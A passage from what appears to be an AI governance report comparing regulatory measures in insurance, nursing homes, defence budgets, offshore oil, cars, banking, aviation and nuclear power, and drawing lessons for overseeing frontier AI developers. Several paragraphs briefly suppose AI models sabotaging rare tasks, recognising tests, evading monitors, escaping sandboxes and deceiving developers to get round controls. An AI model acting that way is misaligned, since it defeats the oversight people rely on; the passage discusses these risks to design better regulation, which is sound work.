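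Congress hoped that insurers would lower their premiums, but an insurer can also raise its ratio by spending more on claims, and the refund formula makes this attractive. Suppose the insurer with $79 in claims could negotiate lower hospital prices and cut its claims to $75. Its refund would rise from $1 to $5, so its customers would get the whole $4 in savings and the insurer would still have to pay its negotiators. If it let its claims rise to $80 instead, it would owe no refund and still keep $20. In later years it could keep more, because the law limits the percentage an insurer keeps, not the dollar amount. With $88 in claims it could charge $110, if customers would pay that much, and keep $22.

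*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers whose ratios were too low before the law with insurers that already met the minimum or were exempt as non-profits. In the individual market, the first group had been about 8 points below the minimum. Its ratio rose 7.3 points more than past trends and the other insurers' experience would predict, so the rule worked almost perfectly, judged by the ratio alone.

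Claims costs per customer rose by about 7 percent on the same basis, and by 11 percent in 2013. In the group market the estimated rise was 2 percent, too imprecise to rule out no effect. Premiums in the individual market may have dipped in the first year, but any dip faded. The average estimate was a fall of 2.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a 7 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. "Premiums unchanged" is therefore a fair summary, although a modest saving is possible.

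Cicala and colleagues found that relabelling office costs as care could not explain the increase. Spending on quality improvement was only about 1 percent of premiums, and accounting adjustments raised the ratio by just 2 points more at insurers that would otherwise have owed refunds than at other insurers. Most of the extra money paid for medical claims, which an honest auditor could have approved.

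It's less clear what customers got for the money. Insurers may have offered more generous coverage, which would benefit customers, or they may have bargained less hard over prices. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket. An influx of sicker customers is unlikely to explain the increase, because even if enrolment had grown by 20 percent, the newcomers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing customers.

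The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, cited refunds and higher ratios as evidence of success. It estimated consumers' savings by calculating what premiums would have been if insurers had the same claims costs but their old ratios. But the rule had probably raised those claims costs, and the estimate did not account for that.

Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe (2020), in *Health Insurers’ Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, found that plans both above and below the required minimum managed their ratios towards it. A minimum can therefore lead the best performers to lower their ratios, as well as leading the worst to raise theirs.

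### Wall art and company parties

Some relabelling did happen, but too little to explain the rise in claims. Much of the argument was over "quality improvement", which counts towards the ratio. The current regulation, eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*, allows activities such as coordinating a patient's care or preventing hospital infections. Its fourteen exclusions include marketing, fraud prevention and anything designed mainly to control costs. The fourteenth excludes every activity that the regulation doesn't expressly include, unless the government approves it. Doubtful cases therefore count against the insurer, much as Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful AI research as capability work.

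For over a decade, however, the regulation defined the activities but did not specify which related expenses counted. HHS (2022), the federal health department, found that some insurers included only the salaries of people doing the work, while others added a share of their marketing, lobbying and corporate overhead. HHS responded by allowing only direct expenses. Its examples of excluded expenses include rent, wall art, and company parties and retreats.

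Some commenters objected that people who improve quality need offices and computers too. HHS answered that an insurer would be renting the building anyway, the same additionality test that evaluators apply to charities. It agreed to count employee benefits in proportion to the time spent on quality work. If a nurse spends 60 percent of her week coordinating care, the insurer can count 60 percent of her salary and health cover, but none of the cost of her desk. CMS later applied the same ban on overhead to insurers that run Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, according to the consultancy Myers and Stauffer.

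Auditors also found that some insurers had agreed to pay doctors or hospitals a "bonus" whenever the insurer's ratio fell below the minimum. The bonus counted as spending on care, so customers got no refund. Sometimes the money went to a parent company that owned both the insurer and the hospital, rather than to anyone who treated patients. HHS now counts a bonus only if it depends on documented clinical or quality standards. It admits that such schemes are hard to spot in insurers' reports, which give only a total for each state and market.

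Insurers could also exploit uncertainty about their costs. At the end of each year, they have to estimate the cost of treatment that patients have received but the insurer hasn't yet paid for. Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Accounting Discretion and Regulation*, found that insurers consistently overestimated this cost when an accurate estimate would have triggered refunds. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Insurers are overestimating costs, lowering rebates owed to policyholders*, the researchers estimated that about 14 percent of insurers did this deliberately, and that it cost customers hundreds of millions of dollars.

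### From self-reported staff to payroll

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) includes staffing in the nursing home star ratings it publishes for families. Until 2018 it relied on the homes' own reports, which covered only a narrow period around each annual inspection (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, 2019). A home that expected inspectors could add shifts that week and report them truthfully. In 2018 CMS switched to payroll records, which give the hours worked on every day of the year.

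Geng and Stevenson (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, used a year of the new records and found that staffing varied widely from day to day and was particularly low at weekends. McKnight's, in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, reports that the study covered 15,399 homes and that 70 percent of them had claimed more staff under the old system. The gap was widest at for-profit homes. HealthDay (2019) reports that 54 percent of the homes met the total staffing CMS expected on fewer than one day in five.

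The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2018) recounts that a 2018 *New York Times* analysis also found lower staffing at seven in ten homes, with an average decrease of 12 percent. Some homes may really have had extra staff around inspections, so false reporting may not explain the whole decrease. Either way, families had been choosing homes using figures that didn't describe an ordinary week.

Even an accurate average can hide large daily swings in staffing, and extra aides on Wednesday do nothing for a resident who needs help getting to the toilet on a badly staffed Sunday. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* described Beechtree, a home in Ithaca, New York, whose payroll records roughly matched what it had reported. Beechtree had one aide for every eight residents on its best days and one for every eighteen on its worst.

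Daily figures let CMS penalize homes for their worst days. In July 2018 it said it would lower the rating of any home that had gone seven or more days without a registered nurse. But the homes still submit the records themselves. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, reviewed 2018 data and found that CMS used the daily records to rate homes but not to enforce the legal daily minimums.

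### The falls that homes left out

The same ratings include an outcome measure, the share of residents who have a fall with a major injury, such as a broken hip. These injuries are very concrete outcomes, but the homes report the falls too, and a home that reports more of them gets a worse score.

Prachi Sanghavi, a health researcher, and her colleagues checked nursing homes' reports of falls against the bills that hospitals send to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Hospitals send these bills to get paid and have no stake in a nursing home's rating. The bills from 2011 to 2015 showed 150,828 major-injury falls among nursing home residents, of which the homes had reported 57.5 percent (Medical Xpress, 2020). Homes were much less likely to report falls among Black, Asian and Hispanic residents than among white residents.

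Publicity didn't fix the underreporting. In 2025, HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* found almost the same rate of omission as Sanghavi had. The inspector general's slides, which LTCCC (2026) published, count about 42,900 serious falls in one year, and 1,911 of the residents who fell died during the hospital stay. Both studies count only falls that led to a hospital bill, so they can't establish how many injuries homes leave out in total.

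The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls, which made the rates misleading for families comparing homes. Families could still have compared them if every home had left out 43 percent of its falls. But suppose one home has 10 serious falls and reports 9, and another of the same size has 15 and reports 5. The second looks almost twice as safe, although its residents fall 50 percent more often. OIG concluded that low published rates probably reflected missing reports more than care in preventing falls. CMS accepted OIG's recommendation to make the data complete and accurate but hasn't yet carried it out.

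The industry distorted both its staffing figures and its figures on falls when it reported them itself. Once the staffing figures came from payroll records, they were probably more trustworthy than the figures on falls, even though falls are much closer to what families care about. Whether outcomes are a better measure than inputs for AI therefore depends partly on who counts the outcomes.

### A minimum that nobody enforced

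In May 2024 CMS went beyond ratings and set national staffing minimums. Each home would have to provide 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and have a registered nurse on site at all times. A home with 100 residents would need 348 hours of nursing a day, or 43.5 eight-hour shifts. Registered nurses would have to work at least 55 of those hours, whereas the older rule required a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours a day.

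The payroll system could have supplied the data to check all this, but the rule never took effect. Industry groups and Republican-led states sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025). Two federal courts struck down the minimums in 2025, one of them on the ground that HHS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. That July, Congress barred CMS from enforcing the minimums through September 2034. The government dropped its appeals in September 2025, according to *CMS Issues Rule Repealing Minimum Staffing Mandate*, by the industry association VHCA.

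CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) removed the minimums from the regulations, effective February 2026. CMS now argued that a single standard ignored differences in residents' needs and the local supply of nurses, and that rural and tribal homes might have to close. These are serious objections, since a resident whose home closes may be worse off than one in an understaffed home. But because nobody enforced the minimums, there is no evidence on whether homes would have hired more nurses, closed, or made their hours look better.

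### NATO's percentages

NATO's members set a spending guideline of 2 percent of GDP in 2006. At the 2014 Wales summit, those below it agreed to aim to reach it within a decade. Only three members met the guideline that year. By 2025 the alliance expected every member with armed forces to meet it, although it had no power to fine those that didn't. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and American threats to withdraw protection explain the increase much better than the guideline does, though the guideline gave the United States a number to cite when making those threats.

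NATO's common definition of military spending is fairly strict in places. It counts police forces only to the extent that they have military training and equipment and could realistically be deployed abroad with the army. But it counts soldiers' pensions in full, though these add nothing to current military capability. For years Greece spent well over NATO's target of 2 percent of GDP, but most of the money went to personnel, including pensions. Partly for this reason, the Wales pledge included a second guideline, that members should spend a fifth of their military budgets on major equipment and related research.

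The definition also left governments some choice over what to include. Britain met the guideline in 2015 after adding items it had previously left out, such as war pensions and contributions to United Nations peacekeeping. A House of Commons committee concluded that NATO's rules allowed the additions, but that Britain would have missed 2 percent without them. A country can also reach the guideline without spending more if its economy shrinks. A military budget of 1.9 percent of GDP becomes 2.02 percent if GDP falls by 6 percent.

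At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members raised their defence spending commitment to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is for core military needs, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes, including infrastructure, cyber defence, civil preparedness and the arms industry. Governments can easily relabel ordinary spending to fit the second category, because they build roads and ports anyway. Italian politicians soon suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily had military value. American officials objected to creative accounting, and Italy's infrastructure ministry said that counting the bridge wasn't on the agenda.

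NATO separately gives each member capability targets, such as how many brigades or air defence units it must be able to provide. These outputs are much closer to what would matter in a war. Spain used them to argue against the new spending percentage in 2025, saying it could meet its targets by spending 2.1 percent of GDP. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, replied that the alliance was convinced Spain would need 3.5 percent. The public can't judge who is right, because the details of the targets are mostly secret.

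Other governments can judge a NATO member's progress, at least in part. NATO staff assess each member, and the members then discuss the assessment under a "consensus minus one" rule, so the country under review can't block it. Anthropic had more power over METR's October review than a NATO member has over its assessment. Still, a brigade can exist on paper without enough ammunition, so capability targets need inspection just as budgets do.

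### A question instead of a percentage

The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, last revised in September 2024, guides prosecutors who are deciding how to treat a company under investigation. They ask how the people, money and technology available for compliance compare with what the rest of the company has, and whether there is an imbalance between its technology for finding market opportunities and its technology for detecting and reducing risks. The guidance doesn't set a number for spending or staffing.

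A prosecutor could ask Larch, the hypothetical AI developer, the same question. Its managers would have to explain why its safety researchers each have half as much computing power as its other researchers, and they might have a good answer. No ratio guarantees a pass, so Larch would gain little by renaming a team to improve its ratio. But it couldn't know in advance how much computing power would be enough, and two prosecutors might disagree. Prosecutors also usually ask only after misconduct is suspected.

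### Records that somebody else needs

Hospital bills revealed the unreported falls because a separate organisation had produced the bills for its own reasons. Payroll records are weaker evidence because the nursing home produces and submits them, but the hours in them should match the wages that staff receive. Insurers cheated mostly where the transaction involved no independent party. A hospital will notice if an insurer falsely claims to have paid its bill. But nobody outside the insurer knows what it really expects next month's bills to be, and a parent company that receives a "bonus" has no reason to complain.

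If an AI developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's invoices could confirm its total computing power. They wouldn't show how much went to safety, because the developer writes the labels in the compute log. An independent cloud provider would also be a more reliable source than one that owns a large stake in the developer.

Definitions helped most when they settled doubtful cases in advance. HHS's ban on counting overhead is crude, since quality staff need office space, but an auditor can apply it without guessing anyone's motives. A definition also has to stay the same long enough to allow comparisons. Britain's additions were legitimate, but they made it impossible to tell from the headline figure whether its forces had gained anything.

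The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose an insurer overstates its costs by $5 million to avoid a refund of the same amount, and auditors catch one such case in ten. If the insurer only has to pay the refund it dodged, cheating costs it $0.5 million on average and saves it $5 million. The penalty would have to be at least $50 million to remove the incentive. Eckles, one of the researchers who found the inflated estimates, suggests two cheaper remedies. Regulators could count only costs that insurers have already paid, or correct for past overestimates once the bills are in. Under the second remedy, the insurer would only delay the refund, and nobody would have to prove that it had cheated.

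## What happened when other regulators relied on results, tests and safety arguments

Regulators of health insurers and nursing homes mostly counted money, hours and injuries. Other regulators have tested products before sale, set limits on estimated risk, or made companies explain in writing how they would prevent a disaster. These methods come closer to what the public wants to know, but some companies cheated and others misled themselves. Most regulators kept the original measure and added a different kind of evidence.

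### What a rule can govern

A regulator can step in when a company plans its work, carries it out, or produces results. At a meat plant, it could require a plan for preventing contamination, require a particular refrigerator, or limit the bacteria in the finished meat. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that limits on results work well when officials can measure the results cheaply, and that equipment rules work well when companies are alike and their technology is stable. If neither condition holds, it may be better to require planning, since each company knows more about its own hazards than officials do. Neither condition holds for frontier AI, because nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe and the technology changes every few months.

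The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study for the US pipeline safety agency, also classifies rules by whether they target one cause of harm or the whole problem. The table pairs the study's industrial examples with hypothetical ones for AI.

| Target | Rules about means | Rules about ends |
|---|---|---|
| One cause of harm | Install a certain type of valve (AI: use a fifth of computing power for safety research) | Keep sulphur dioxide below a limit (AI: block 99 percent of dangerous requests in a test) |
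| The whole problem | Analyse the risks and run a safety programme (AI: write a safety case) | Prevent releases of hazardous substances (AI: cause no catastrophe, or pay for the harm) |

The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* classes laws that require safety cases as rules about means, although people often call them "performance-based". It explains that an accident doesn't in itself break the British or Norwegian offshore rules, but may lead officials to investigate whether the operator analysed its risks properly and followed its plans. An accepted safety case therefore shows that an official found the argument convincing, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in risk.

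The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), by a member of the committee and its staff director, says such rules can be valuable against rare disasters with complicated causes that vary from site to site, provided that companies can write good plans and officials can judge them. Judging those plans takes a lot of work. Canada's pipeline regulator told the committee that auditing one company's management programmes took nearly a year.

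In the late 1990s, American meat plants had to identify where contamination could occur and set a limit at each point. Coglianese and Lazer report that in-depth reviews of 47 plants found significant violations at 44 of them, usually because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review every plan. Even so, salmonella in the sampled meat fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. There was no comparison group, so the planning rule may not have caused all of the decline.

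A company also has little reason to write down a hazard that inspectors wouldn't find and that would be expensive to fix. Companies' inside knowledge makes them better planners than officials, but it lets them leave out whatever is inconvenient.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended replacing Britain's detailed offshore rules with safety cases. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. In it, the operator had to show that it had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as was reasonably practicable.

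HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare risk before and after planned improvements. Calculations based on the operators' own figures showed expected deaths across the 13 installations falling from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70 percent, if the operators completed the planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. HSE also warned that the regulations were probably only one of several causes.

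Managers had trouble separating those causes too. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to the Cullen report, which had recommended the regulations. Many managers found the process too bureaucratic, and HSE estimated the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

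Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations, many of them only after operators had committed to major improvements. By March 1995, HSE had also sent operators 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. The acceptance rate was therefore much less informative than the list of changes companies had to make.

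Later figures on oil and gas leaks, which can cause explosions like the one on Piper Alpha, are encouraging but inconclusive. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp estimate that leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40 percent in total. Their data start after the regulations took effect, so the study can't compare the two systems. The downward trend is also no longer statistically significant once they take oil prices into account.

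The severity of the leaks gives a better clue. Lauder (2012), in *Major Hazard (Asset Integrity) Key Performance Indicators in use in the UK*, gives the industry's counts:

| Year | All reported leaks | Major and significant | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996/97 | 226 | 148 | 78 |
| 2004/05 | 265 | 83 | 182 |
| 2011/12 | 126 | 51 | 75 |

Between 1996 and 2005, serious leaks fell by 44 percent while minor ones more than doubled. Platforms may have had more small leaks, or companies may have become more willing to report them. Serious leaks are harder to overlook, so their decline is probably better evidence about safety than the rise in the total.

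Many offshore platforms were in bad repair even though they had accepted safety cases. HSE inspected almost 100 platforms between 2004 and 2007. *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (Izundu, 2007) reports that more than half of the basic assets HSE examined were in poor condition, and *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (SHP, 2009) mentions maintenance backlogs of 26,000 hours. Lauder, who worked for the industry's trade body, called the results a wake-up call for the regulator as well as the companies.

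A safety case may depend on fire pumps and shutdown valves working, which becomes less likely the longer they go without maintenance. In 2009 the industry began sharing figures on leaks, faults found by independent examiners, and overdue maintenance of equipment needed to prevent major accidents. An AI developer whose safety case depends on a monitor could likewise report how often the monitor was switched off and how many of its alerts went unread.

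American offshore operators adopted off-the-shelf safety programmes instead of writing ones that suited their own platforms, and they audited themselves. The National Academies report that the regulator replaced these self-audits with outside ones. But the regulator lacked the capacity to accredit the auditors, so it gave that job to a centre run by the industry's trade association.

### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

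On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, written by BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the findings quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

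Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the government in *The Nimrod Review*. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40 percent of the hazards open but gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that it had finished.

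The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Long after the aircraft was designed, engineers had added equipment for refuelling in flight, which made it possible for fuel to reach a hot pipe. Some of the 30 years of flying came before that change, so they were not evidence that the aircraft that caught fire was safe. Likewise, a clean record with earlier AI models may be only weak evidence that a model with new tools or more freedom to act is safe.

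Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents by people who knew the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. Britain set up an independent regulator for military aviation. Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Judiciary of England and Wales), that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

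### Low injury rates at Texas City

Measuring results doesn't help much if the results have little to do with the main danger. On 23 March 2005 workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In 2004 the refinery had reported the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry average. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that this rate had given a false picture of the risk of an explosion.

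The rate counted each recordable injury once, whether it was a cut that needed stitches or a death. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, the year of the record. The refinery's bonus scheme used the injury rate as its only safety measure. This encouraged managers to prevent slips and strains, but precautions against those, such as better boots, do not stop a tower from overflowing.

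Suppose a refinery cuts minor injuries from 20 a year to 7, while the annual chance of an explosion that kills 15 people rises from 1 to 3 percent. Expected deaths from explosions triple, from 0.15 to 0.45 a year. But in 97 years out of 100 there is no explosion, and the refinery's managers would see only the fall in injuries. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a decline in offensive chatbot answers, which are common, as evidence that its agents are less likely to escape.

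Texas City did have more relevant warnings. The same vent system had released flammable material at least eight times in the previous decade. A federal rule also required the refinery to analyse its hazards, write operating procedures and audit itself every three years. The Chemical Safety Board found that federal officials had carried out few of the thorough inspections needed to enforce that rule.

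In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting leaks by severity, along with milder warning signs such as relief valves opening or inspections running late. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* recommends working with industry to collect such data, but warns that near misses may not track the risk of a disaster closely enough to be the basis for legal limits. A legal limit would also give companies a reason to stop recording near misses, as nursing homes stopped recording falls.

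### Cars that recognised the test

Regulators in Europe and the United States used to rely mainly on laboratory tests of car exhaust. Each car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published the results of testing three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so Volkswagen couldn't easily blame road conditions. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had cheated on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software it used to do so.

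Carmakers also had legal ways to do well in the laboratory, such as choosing favourable tyres and temperatures. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the road tests, found that the gap between official carbon dioxide figures for new European cars and those from ordinary driving grew from about 9 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent in 2015. Anyone who looked only at laboratory results would have greatly overestimated how much cleaner cars had become.

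The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by adding tests that it didn't describe to carmakers in advance. The European Union, which had already been working on road tests, made them compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first it allowed cars to emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. It later cut the multiple to 1.43.

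The closest AI equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road is monitoring models during ordinary work, which is much harder. An engine produces exhaust continuously, so an hour of driving gives plenty of data. But if a model sabotages one task in a million, an inspector who examines 10,000 tasks has only a 1 percent chance of seeing any sabotage.

Volkswagen's engineers also knew which signs of a test their software checked for, and investigators could find those signs in the code. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, from clues its developers haven't noticed, so keeping the test secret is less effective.

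### Banks that estimated their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. Riskier loans need more capital. Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, let large banks estimate those risks with their own models if supervisors approved the models. A bank with a lower estimate could lend the same amount with less capital, which usually made it more profitable.

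*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines how German banks used this freedom. The banks introduced their models for one group of loans at a time, so the researchers could compare each bank's loans under the new system with those still under the old one. They found that banks systematically understated risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the study put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

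The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, so they seem to have known that these borrowers were riskier than the official estimates implied. A regulator could similarly compare an AI developer's risk report with decisions that cost the developer money. If a company tells the government that its agents are almost certain to behave but won't let them handle its own payroll, the payroll decision deserves more weight.

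Regulators kept the banks' models but limited how far a low estimate could reduce capital. Rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis set a minimum leverage ratio, which requires a bank to have capital worth at least 3 percent of its total exposures, however safe it thinks they are. A 2017 agreement added a floor on model-based estimates of risk, set at 72.5 percent of the result from the regulators' standard method. Countries have been phasing in the floor at different speeds.

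A bank with $100 billion of business loans that the standard method counts in full would need $8 billion of capital under that method, because the basic requirement is 8 percent of the risk-adjusted total. The table shows what happens when the bank uses its own model.

| Bank's estimate of risk, compared with the standard method | Model alone | Plus leverage ratio | Plus 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
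| 80% | $6.4 billion | $6.4 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 50% | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 30% | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $5.8 billion |

With the floor in place, the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate from 50 to 30 percent. It still gains by lowering it from 80 to 72.5 percent, so supervisors have to keep checking the models. The leverage ratio would be a poor rule by itself because it treats safe and risky loans alike. A bank that can't lend any more then has a reason to replace its safe loans with risky ones that pay higher interest.

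AI regulators don't have a standard method to base such a floor on. Bank regulators can draw on decades of defaults, and researchers could tell that the German banks had underestimated risk because borrowers defaulted more often than the banks' models had predicted. Nobody can check an AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk that way.

### Checking how engineers wrote the software

Since testing can't confirm aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, regulators also examine how engineers wrote the software. American and European regulators accept the DO-178C standard, which is stricter when the consequences of failure are worse. If an error could cause a crash, the developer has to meet 71 objectives, and someone independent has to check the work for 30 of them. If the worst outcome is minor, the developer has to meet only 26.

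One objective concerns decisions that depend on several conditions. Suppose a program opens a valve only if A and B are both true. Engineers must show that changing either condition alone can change the outcome. This takes three tests: both true, only A true, and only B true. If ten conditions all have to be true, 11 tests are enough, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. Engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

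None of this proves that the software fails only once in a billion hours. Nobody can measure a failure rate that low, so regulators accept careful work instead. This seems to have worked well in aviation, where coding errors have caused few if any airliner crashes. It gives much less protection when a program meets its requirements but the requirements are wrong.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed each aircraft's nose down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. The program was working as Boeing had specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds, so it rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic. That rating allowed Boeing to let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time.

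Boeing's own employees had also done much of the certification work on the American regulator's behalf. In 2020 Congress gave the regulator more control over such employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. It also called for a review of the assumptions companies make about how pilots will react.

An AI developer could apply much of this standard to the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that cuts off its internet access. But engineers train the model itself instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they can't trace a requirement such as "don't deceive the user" to a piece of code.

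### Indicators and inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined several kinds of evidence since 2000. Plant operators report indicators such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, and the NRC gives each result a colour. Up to three shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation is green, and worse results are white, yellow or red. The NRC also stations inspectors at every plant and grades the problems they find with the same four colours.

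Many of those grades depend on how much the problem raises the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million per year is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red. As a plant's results get worse, the NRC sends more inspectors, and it can eventually order the plant to shut down. The NRC therefore uses the indicators to help decide where inspectors should look, but it still inspects plants with green results.

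Indicators can still distort behaviour. Some in the nuclear industry worried that counting manual shutdowns would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. An AI developer could similarly hesitate to switch off a misbehaving agent if a regulator counted how often it did so.

The combination also failed badly at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Less than a centimetre of lining was holding back the high-pressure water inside. The plant's indicators had been green, but none of them measured corrosion of the lid. Inspectors had also missed the hole. Courts later convicted two former plant workers of misleading the NRC about the lid's condition.

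The NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids, and in 2006 it began paying more attention to whether staff felt able to raise safety concerns. It could make checks for a newly discovered fault like this one routine because the plants run for decades and many have similar designs. AI regulators will have less time to learn from each failure before the next model arrives.

The NRC's risk estimates also rest on long records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. AI developers have no comparable record of how often monitors fail when a model is trying to evade them, so colour grades based on the chance of a catastrophe would mostly reflect the assessor's judgement. The METR employees working inside Anthropic are the closest thing AI has to resident inspectors, but Anthropic can send them away, which a nuclear operator can't do with its inspectors.

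## Compute floors or risk limits: what AI rules ask now and what is proposed

Most AI rules require a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk and then to follow that description. None of the main rules sets a minimum amount of computing power for safety or a maximum probability of disaster, though researchers have proposed both. No AI regulator stations inspectors at every developer the way the NRC does at nuclear plants.

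### What present rules examine

The table sorts five sets of rules by what they examine and who checks. It also includes a private rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Rule or rating | What it examines | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Procedures, model reports and, without a number, resources | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Procedures, published reports, very serious incidents | The state can sue, but there is no routine audit |
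| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | The state, again without a routine audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Much the same | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Procedures | Company staff, an outside evaluator and a board committee |
| AI Safety Index | Procedures, research, benchmark scores, incidents | Seven reviewers, mostly from public evidence |

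The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an input rule. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models promise to give the people who manage risk enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. The code doesn't say how much is enough, so it resembles the American prosecutors' question about compliance budgets more than a quota. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable under criteria they wrote themselves.

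The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) uses an input only to decide which models it covers, namely those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such models must publish a safety framework and comply with it if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches outside assessment, but the law doesn't require the company to hire an assessor. The company must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

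SB 53 covers outcomes by requiring incident reports within 15 days, but it defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. An escape that injures nobody would normally count only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California could therefore receive no reports in a year with hundreds of sandbox escapes, and would learn little from milder events that might warn of a serious one.

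New York and Illinois follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition is Illinois's annual audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the company complied with the law's section on frameworks, recommend improvements, and assess its internal controls in detail. That assessment includes whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power, which a headcount can't show.

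The company may redact the audit report to protect trade secrets or security before publishing it and sending it to the state. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. Illinois officials could be in the same position as the British committee that asked for METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic. Other American legislators are considering audits too. A draft federal bill would have the government license the auditors, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

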